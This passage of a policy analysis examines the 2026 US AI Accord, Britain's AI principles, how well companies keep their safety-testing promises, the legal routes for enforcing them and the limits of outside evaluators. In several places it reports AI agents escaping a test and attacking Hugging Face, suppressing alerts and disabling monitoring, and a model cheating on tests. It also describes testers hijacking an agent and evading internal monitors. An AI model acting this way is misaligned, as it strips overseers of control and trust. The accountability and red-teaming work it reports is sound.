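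The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. If the period began that day, it ends on 12 February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force commissioned a study from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses; and how to control models and hold someone accountable for them.

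In November two senators, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds, wrote to Clayton about AI-enabled cyberattacks. They said "a coordinated national strategy" was missing and asked the White House to speed up defensive AI tools and set strong security standards for autonomous agents, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

### What the December deadlines require

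On 3 December, task force members met representatives of the six companies and agreed on the Accord's first dates. Some items are firmer commitments than others.

| What the companies are to do | Date | Verb, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
| Announce how and when they will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" |
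| Have minimum internal standards for their controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim" |

The companies "committed" most firmly to having standards, but these are internal, so a company can apparently write easy ones and still meet the deadline. The wording is weakest on the board committee's review of whether a company is keeping its promises. A company whose committee first meets in March can still say that it aimed for January.

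By New Year, a company must announce when it will have the controls that keep its models out of other people's systems, but it doesn't have to have them in place by then. The White House's statement refers only to "a roadmap and timeline for implementing" them, according to the fuller quotation in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The government and the companies also haven't fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Semafor's coverage.

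The order of the dates is also a little awkward, because auditors are due a month before the minimum standards and so may at first have nothing agreed to audit against. The gap could help if companies let the auditors comment on the draft standards. The statement as reported gives no date for a first audit.

Some reports made the promises sound firmer than they were. LaCasse, writing for a privacy professionals' association, described "a set of binding deadlines" and cited Semafor. But Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), wrote of "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord". LaCasse also says that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing a date. A deadline without a known penalty isn't legally binding, but it can still be useful because outsiders can count how many companies have named an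 auditor by New Year's Day.

The deadline may have required little extra work from at least one company, OpenAI, which had already announced its agreements with four outside evaluators in November. It is unclear whether any of them counts as an "auditor" under the Accord, since several will study models rather than check controls.

The timing may have both political and administrative reasons, and the dates alone can't show which mattered more. The Democrats had won Congress a month earlier, and the new members take their seats in January, when lawmakers expect new debates about AI safety. Companies that want to avoid a law, or a president who opposes one, would benefit from having auditors in place by then. The task force also has an administrative reason to want results in January, because its 120 days run out in February.

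### How much does the Accord oblige anyone to do?

Under the Accord, companies monitor their own models and an outsider checks the monitoring. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Six companies could therefore hire six auditors who use different methods, and their results might be impossible to compare.

Trump defended leaving the work to the companies by pointing to the models' complexity. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," he said, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. He has a point about the difficulty, but CAISI's evaluations show that outsiders can examine these models when developers let them.

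The results go to the company's board. None of the four layers includes publishing them or reporting them to the government, although a company could choose to publish. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said at the White House that the public needed to be confident the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Audits seem unlikely to give people that confidence if they can't read the findings. Sarah Myers West, a co-director of the research group AI Now and a former FTC adviser, told the Associated Press that the companies' commitments under Biden had included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the Accord lacks.

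She is right about publication, and the 2023 commitments did more to inform outsiders about what a company had found. But the Accord improves on them in other ways. It makes a named team and a board committee responsible, covers training, and sets dates for some of its promises. It may also make directors more likely to hear about a company's findings.

Under the Accord, only the company can stop a model, presumably including through a board committee if the full board lets it. The external auditor has no veto. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the Accord "is no substitute for hard law" and leaves companies a lot of freedom. He also said that new generations of models now arrive within weeks. Companies have 93 days after the signing to hire an auditor, so a company could release a new model or two before anyone outside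 checks its controls.

Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, doubted that safety testers would be free to speak, telling the Associated Press that both internal teams and hired evaluators can come under undue pressure. Such cases are hard to judge from outside. In October, for example, three researchers said OpenAI had fired them, and they posted that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information.

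No penalty has been announced for breaching the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. A company that breaks its word could still lose customers' trust or face a claim that it deceived them, as OpenAI does in California. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, as arguing that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm. Anthropic already warns investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

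The signatories' best argument is that they could begin at once, while Congress was deadlocked. "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do," Zuckerberg said. That argument is reasonable for a few months, but it will look weaker if the companies later cite the Accord as a reason not to legislate, especially since they agreed in its text that a law might eventually make sense.

### Joint standards and competition law

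The Accord leaves common standards for the companies to settle at future meetings. According to a second-hand report, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also involved in a standards body of their own.

Whether such a body would be legal depends mostly on what its members agreed to do. Rivals in many industries write technical standards together, and a shared method for measuring how much a model helps with cyberattacks would let customers and governments compare products. The legal risk is greater if the companies agree not to release models above a certain level of ability before a certain date, because competition authorities could see that as restricting supply. Smaller developers might also complain that three market leaders had written a standard only they could afford to meet.

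The agreements most likely to slow the race therefore also carry the most legal risk. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Trump's signature on a voluntary pledge doesn't exempt anyone from antitrust law. The chairman of the FTC, which shares responsibility for enforcing that law, sits on the task force, so the companies know whom to ask about it.

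### The Dumfries House Principles

The British response began in September, when King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran confidential talks. The talks led to ten principles for AI, launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, the day after the American deadlines. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) reports that the principles aim to express human values and limits, not "to prescribe a regulatory system".

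King Charles III and tech leaders unveiled principles under which AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans should always control it (WSOC-TV, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*). Developers must address "potential existential risks". Only humans may decide to kill or convict someone, or to deny them care or liberty. Other principles concern work, the environment and fair sharing of AI's benefits.

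Reports differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. Freedom Bunker, also citing the BBC, reports that the companies helped draft the principles and agreed to them, but that none formally signed. It says royal sources treated the companies' help with the drafting and attendance at the launch as signs of voluntary support. A signature would have changed little, because the principles include no enforcement and no reporting requirement.

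The principles are a weaker safety promise than the Accord, which at least has auditors and dates. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but said engineers still had to put them into practice. For him, that means deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system as it changes, and being ready to intervene when something goes wrong.

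The principles are more ambitious about what governments should do. They call for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that replicates itself, and attacks on critical systems. They also call for anyone who builds dangerous capabilities without safeguards to be held accountable. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that week that AI had reached a "tipping point". Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in January 2027, and he wants its leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI in Manchester that November.

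## Do companies keep their testing promises, and what follows if they do not?

AI companies mostly keep the promises that are easy to show, such as publishing a report on a new model. Outsiders find much less evidence that companies keep promises about their internal work, and the leading developers have weakened their most expensive promise, which is to stop. The pledges contain no penalties, but nine American states are suing OpenAI under older laws against misleading the public, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating the industry on similar grounds.

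### How 16 companies scored on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check of the 2023 White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They covered the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had used outside red-teamers, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

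The average score was 52%. OpenAI came top with 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. (The paper's text also gives Anthropic and Microsoft 83%, but the group averages it reports are too low for both figures to be right.)

Three of the indicators covered whether a company had red-teamed its models internally, whether it had used outside testers, and whether the tests covered every danger named in the commitment. Only Anthropic and OpenAI met the third. The other 14 companies had published no adequate evidence that they had tested for all the dangers. Anthropic and OpenAI were also the only companies to get credit for sharing information with the government, because of their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

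Companies did much better on disclosures that help sales. All 16 reported what their models could do, which companies want customers to know anyway.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 barely develop models of their own, so the commitment never suited them well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with 67%, and only Anthropic had disclosed a programme for detecting employees who might steal the files.

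The highest average score, 92% for labelling AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because companies that don't make audio or image models got the points automatically. The seven companies that do make them averaged 84%.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 43% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. The study can't show that signing changed companies' behavior, because it doesn't compare them with companies that never signed. Economists used that kind of comparison to expose the weakness of the chemical industry's scheme.

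### Why the scores measure disclosure

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate company document, but the company may have done the work without disclosing it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe how they protect their model weights. The 17% is therefore poor evidence of how easy the weights are to steal, but it strongly suggests that the public cannot find out.

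A high score can also be misleading. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, into a single week. A whistleblower told the newspaper that the company had arranged a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. This episode couldn't lower OpenAI's score because Wang and colleagues used only what companies had deliberately disclosed, not leaks or press reports. They credited companies for having red-teamed their models, and a week of red-teaming met that criterion.

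They also gave credit for a good step even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platform prevents the detection of some abuse.

The scoring involved a lot of judgment. The two researchers initially agreed on 76% of the scores, but they would have agreed on about half by guessing at random, since about half of all the answers were "yes". Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments. For example, it is hard to say how much red-teaming is enough when a commitment doesn't specify an amount.

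Transformer's 2024 check relied on people who follow the companies closely and found gaps that a search of company documents might miss. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a capability the commitments specifically mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Grant Fergusson of the digital policy group EPIC said that even when companies say their red-teaming was comprehensive, "we don't actually know the results".

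Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would count as keeping them, and suggest that companies report on their progress after six months. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done about each. Other companies could easily publish a similar page, although each company chooses what to put on its own.

### The Seoul commitments and the AI Safety Index

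Most leading American developers have published the safety frameworks that the Seoul signatories promised to publish by February 2025. But Zhipu, the Chinese signatory now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026, well over a year after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute also told Mistral, another signatory that had missed the deadline, to publish a full framework.

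The index is also one of the few regular checks on the quality of the published frameworks. For the latest edition, the institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence until 3 June 2026 on nine companies and surveyed them, with five responding. Seven experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The overall grade also covers subjects such as privacy and military use, so the grades in the two areas closest to the Seoul promises are more useful here.

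| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Alibaba and DeepSeek were not among the original Seoul signatories, so their grades say nothing about whether anyone kept the promise.

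The report's specific criticisms are more informative than the letters. It found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release a model. It also found that OpenAI's executives could override its internal safety advisory group, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without top executives' agreement. A company can therefore publish its thresholds on time without settling what happens when a model crosses one.

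The index has several weaknesses as a measure of broken promises. The experts choose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades secret, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between an A and an F. The institute is also a campaigner, and its indicators include whether a company answered its survey and whether the company endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. This edition added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, so OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may partly reflect a change in what the index measures.

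eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely a model behaves in use. The summer of 2026 illustrated the point. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, weeks before its agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. The six indicators in that area cover matters such as which dangers a company tests for and whether outsiders can test before release. None of them asks whether the test environment can contain the model.

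### Late and missing test reports in 2025

The White House signatories promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including the results of safety tests. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public on 25 March 2025. It published the first report on the model about three weeks later, and critics complained that it contained little about the safety tests. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

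Google was right that companies often improve a model between a trial version and the final one. But members of the public could already use the trial version, and "experimental" is the company's own label. If companies don't have to report on a model while they call it experimental, they can delay reporting for as long as they like.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model and so didn't need one. That is a reasonable reading of the 2023 promise, which covered only models more powerful than the industry frontier. Wang and colleagues point out that the White House changed this wording for the companies that signed in September 2023 to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Two companies could therefore release equally dangerous models, and only one would be committed to publishing a report.

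Neither episode proves that a company skipped its tests. The harm is that outsiders can't examine the results when they matter most. A report that arrives three weeks late is much better than none, but by then the model may already have millions of users.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

When Anthropic introduced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, it promised to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

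Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This argument is serious because a pause by one company among several would delay dangerous models only slightly, and that company would lose influence over the rest.

The condition still removes most of the pledge's force. A company with a long lead gives up little by pausing. But if two companies are a month apart, neither has a significant lead, and a promise like Anthropic's would not require either of them to stop. The pledge therefore does not bind companies in a close race, when they are under the most pressure to cut corners.

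Anthropic's change is also hard to reconcile with the commitment it accepted in Seoul, where signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The commitment makes no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. It does allow signatories to change their approach if they explain the change publicly, which Anthropic did. So Anthropic can say it followed the procedure, even though it gave up much of the substance of the commitment.

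The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, with some citing what competitors might do. In April 2025, for instance, OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The index's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and the institute urged Anthropic to reverse its own change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes from the report that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting alternative.

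Anthropic and OpenAI both said in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. According to the institute, their support depended on well-funded companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. No company promised to go first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it was over.

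Openly revising a promise is still better than secretly intending to break one that everyone believes. Governments that had been counting on Anthropic to stop found out in February that they shouldn't. But the change also shows that a company can promise a sacrifice years in advance, benefit from the promise in the meantime, and withdraw it when the sacrifice draws near.

### Promises that companies paid to keep

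Companies have sometimes kept a safety promise to their own disadvantage. The clearest example on testing is Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out from its tests that the model would significantly help someone trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. Its policy at the time required stronger safeguards in that situation, and Anthropic put them in place before release, although it had not established that the model was that dangerous. The safeguards include conversation filters that use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless questions from paying customers.

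Anthropic kept its promise, but about a week before the release it had made part of that promise easier to keep. It narrowed its rules on protecting model weights so that they no longer covered some employees with access to the systems that handle the weights.

Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to relax its limits on military use, which shows the company will sometimes give up revenue on principle. But the refusal concerned how customers use a model, so it is only indirect evidence about testing. The Future of Life Institute adds that when Amodei was asked about a military strike in which Anthropic's technology may have played a part, he said he did not know how the system had been used.

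The pauses OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer and autumn of 2026 were costly too, but most followed accidents, and neither company has shown that a written threshold obliged it to stop. The pauses are therefore better evidence that a company will act after an embarrassment than that it will act beforehand because its framework requires it to.

### How a voluntary promise gains legal force

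A company that makes a public promise also makes a statement about itself. If that statement is false, the company could be punished under several kinds of American law, each of which protects different people.

| Legal route | Who can sue | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer protection law | The FTC | A statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices |
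| California's Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general and some local prosecutors; private claimants who lost money or property | For deception, a statement likely to deceive the public |
| Securities fraud | Investors who bought or sold shares | An important false or misleading statement, made knowingly or recklessly, which they relied on and which caused their loss |
| False statements in a share-offering document | Buyers of those shares | An important false statement or omission in the document |
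| Contract | The other party, or someone the contract was meant to benefit | A binding agreement, the claimant's own performance, a breach and a resulting loss |

Deception law is the easiest to use, because the FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone. No general federal law required Facebook to have a particular privacy policy, but the FTC used deception law to accuse it of breaking its voluntary privacy promises to users, and in 2012 Facebook accepted a binding order to change its practices. The FTC later accused it of violating that order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

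Whether a broken promise can be challenged as deception depends largely on its wording. An investigator can check a factual claim such as "We test every model in a sealed environment" against the company's records, but "Safety is at the heart of what we do" is too vague for a court to call false. A promise about the future falls between the two, since the company can say that it meant the promise and later changed its mind. Anthropic's published change of policy would therefore be hard to attack as deception, unless the company had kept advertising the old pledge.

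The FTC must also show that the promise mattered to consumers. That is plausible for a parent who chose a chatbot because the company said it was safe for teenagers, but harder to show for a pledge to the White House about biological weapons, because few subscribers will have read the pledge.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is the most direct attempt so far to punish a developer for what it said about testing. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to hold them. According to the complaint, OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, missed signs, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that agents had already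 escaped, and failed to follow its internal policies.

The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It accuses the company of answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general.

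If the facts are as alleged, the statements about oversight look like the strongest part of the case. They describe what OpenAI was doing at the time, so the company can't defend them by saying its plans changed. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, also cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company had managed to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI could reply that "strict control" never meant perfect control, and that it published its failures rather than deceiving the public about them.

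Deception law is poorly suited to the victims' harm, though, because Hugging Face's servers would have been just as exposed if OpenAI had promised nothing. This may be why California also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, a claim that requires harm or danger to the public but not a misleading statement.

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Whether that would hurt OpenAI depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control were one violation, the total would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If a million Californians had each seen a misleading statement and the court counted each person as a violation, the total would be $2.5 billion. The court order Bonta wants may matter more, because it would require OpenAI to monitor its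 models and secure its test environments.

Eight other states had already sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts: Iowa, Nebraska, Kansas, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana. The central allegation, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026), is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product.

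These cases are mostly about a chatbot's conversations with its users, where consumer law fits better, but some also concern testing. Iowa and Nebraska cite the Hugging Face attack, and Arkansas is among the states asking a court to halt the testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards, according to Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*. If a judge agreed, a state consumer law would have been used to halt testing, which no federal AI statute provides for.

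### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the agency is looking into possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. Keith (2026), citing the Associated Press, writes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the investigation had already been under way for months.

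On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI formal document demands, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what happened internally, as it would to build a deception case. It could also use its power over unfair practices, but it would have to show that a practice causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury, that they can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it.

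On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, whom it did not name. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that people at other AI companies received similar demands, but that the FTC would not say whether OpenAI's executives had. The investigation also covers METR, a research group that Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyse incidents involving their agents. An evaluator's records could show what a company knew and when, but outside testers may write more cautiously if they expect a regulator to read their notes.

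By 4 November the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony. The investigation may end without a case. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Reuters in September that reviews of the logs from the incidents showed AI systems following instructions instead of acting on their own. If the FTC adopts that view, companies will find it harder to blame accidents on unpredictable models.

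An FTC case over a company's first deceptive statement usually ends in an order rather than an immediate fine, but the company faces fines if it later breaks the order. These orders often last 20 years, so a company that settled such a case could have its testing practices under federal supervision until the 2040s, even if Congress never passes a testing law.

### Promises to investors and contracts

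Securities law already applies to listed companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Unlike the FTC, an investor who sues for fraud must prove that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it. The investor must also show that the share price fell because the truth came out. If news of a skipped safety test doesn't lower the share price, shareholders have no loss to recover, even if the model was dangerous.

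The standard is stricter for a company selling shares to the public for the first time. Buyers can sue over an important false statement in the offering document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic published its filing on 26 October 2026, and the offering could raise $100 billion or more, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. If it raised $100 billion and the shares then fell 10% because of a false statement about safety testing, buyers could claim up to $10 billion. No other US penalty for breaking a testing promise would reliably come close to that amount.

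This gives a company a strong reason to describe its testing accurately and to list everything that might go wrong. Anthropic warns in its filing that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, Infobae reports. But a warning can also mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a lawsuit against Alphabet on that basis, over a data-security flaw the company had found but not disclosed. An AI developer whose agents have already broken into other companies' systems could not safely tell investors only that such break-ins might happen.

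Contracts are the strongest legal basis for enforcing testing promises, but they cover the fewest of them. A public pledge is rarely a contract, because the company makes it to everybody and gets nothing definite in return. A bank or government department that buys access to a model can write a testing requirement into the purchase agreement and sue if the developer ignores it. The public can't enforce such a clause and will often never see it.

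A state can also bargain for a promise. In 2025 OpenAI needed clearance from Bonta, among other officials, for a corporate restructuring. He signed a binding agreement that required security commitments from the company, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a Politico report relayed by Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). To enforce such a term, a state has to show only that the company broke it, not that the public was misled. But California could get the agreement only because OpenAI needed its clearance.

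## What can outside testers establish under voluntary terms?

Outside testers can prove that a model has a particular dangerous ability or that a safeguard has a particular flaw. Showing that a model is safe is much harder, and under voluntary terms the developer decides how thoroughly testers can look. A company can fulfill a promise of outside testing by giving testers two days with the public product or four months working alongside its engineers. How much the public learns depends on what testers can see, how long they have, who pays them, who approves their report, and whether the company has to wait for the report before releasing the model.

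Better terms would fix many, but not all, of the weaknesses in current arrangements. For example, they would not settle how to score a model that cheats on tests. In June 2026 METR estimated the length of tasks one OpenAI model could complete, measured by how long they take people, at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

### From the public product to internal records

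Outside testers can find serious flaws by testing the public product. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, then tested the released version. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites.

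CAISI's staff first thought that the product's defences made the flaws useless to attackers. After more work, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. If they had stopped earlier, they would have reported that nobody could exploit the flaws. Testers can prove that a weakness exists by exploiting it, but if their attack fails, they may only have needed more time.

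Testers need a version of the model with fewer safeguards to measure dangerous knowledge, and developers accept this when they do the testing themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both relaxed some outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests when they evaluated each other's public models in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*.

Even with safeguards removed, tests may not reveal everything a model could do after more training. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a statement that reliably judging GPT-4's riskier abilities would require evaluators to test the final version and do additional training themselves. Testing with additional training matters most if someone could steal the model, since a thief could train it further too.

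Government institutes have tested models before release since 2024. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that in the first joint test by the American and British institutes, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 90% of the cyber tasks meant for non-experts and 36% of those at apprentice level. Testers also got past its safeguards and obtained answers it should have withheld. Such a test can reveal a lot about a model, but not whether its developer would notice one of its own agents misbehaving inside the company.

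Outside testers need access to a company's systems and records to find flaws in its internal safeguards. METR's *Updates* describes a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, tried to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in 2026, also successfully. Testing the public product would not have exposed those flaws, because customers never use the monitoring system.

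Arrangements differ widely even when the same evaluator is involved.

| Arrangement | What the tester can see | Main limit | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and British institutes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | The model before release | A test of the model, not of the company's internal controls | The American institute published the results |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | The final model, a version without guardrails, its unedited reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | No deep access to internal systems | OpenAI had to approve the post |
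| METR, review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | The internal version of the report | No other evidence | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Restricted conversations with staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |

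In every case, the developer decides when to release the model, though an evaluator may persuade the developer's managers to wait. CAISI's agreements give it no power to delay a release, and since June 2026 it has not been able to publish its assessments.

### Six days to investigate the Hugging Face attack

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much time matters. OpenAI initially gave two METR researchers and one from Redwood two days on site, but they went back twice and spent six days there in total. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

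Three people could not read everything in that time, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their warning that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident and left out important details.

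The investigators still learned a great deal, including that hundreds of agents had taken part, but they couldn't be sure what they had missed. It helped that OpenAI was willing to extend the visit. A less cooperative company could have ended the investigation after two days and still said truthfully that outsiders had examined the incident.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators should have fewer of these problems because they stay longer and can follow up on what they find. In his September essay, Amodei gave them the job of checking that a company follows its safety practices, reporting incidents, and helping to assess the training process as well as finished models.

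A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started this work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague.

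METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction went too far, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

These terms are much better than METR's previous ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, reports an assessment that METR had agreed to do before the new arrangement began. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's review. Readers had to take METR's word for that, since a company with a veto can also block an unfavourable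 review entirely.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the third, which adds access similar to an employee's.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has first-tier access and is examining what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says new evaluators need time to learn how its models work before they get broader rights. That is a fair reason for caution, but a first-tier evaluator's report is weaker evidence because readers cannot know whether Anthropic would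 have approved a critical one.

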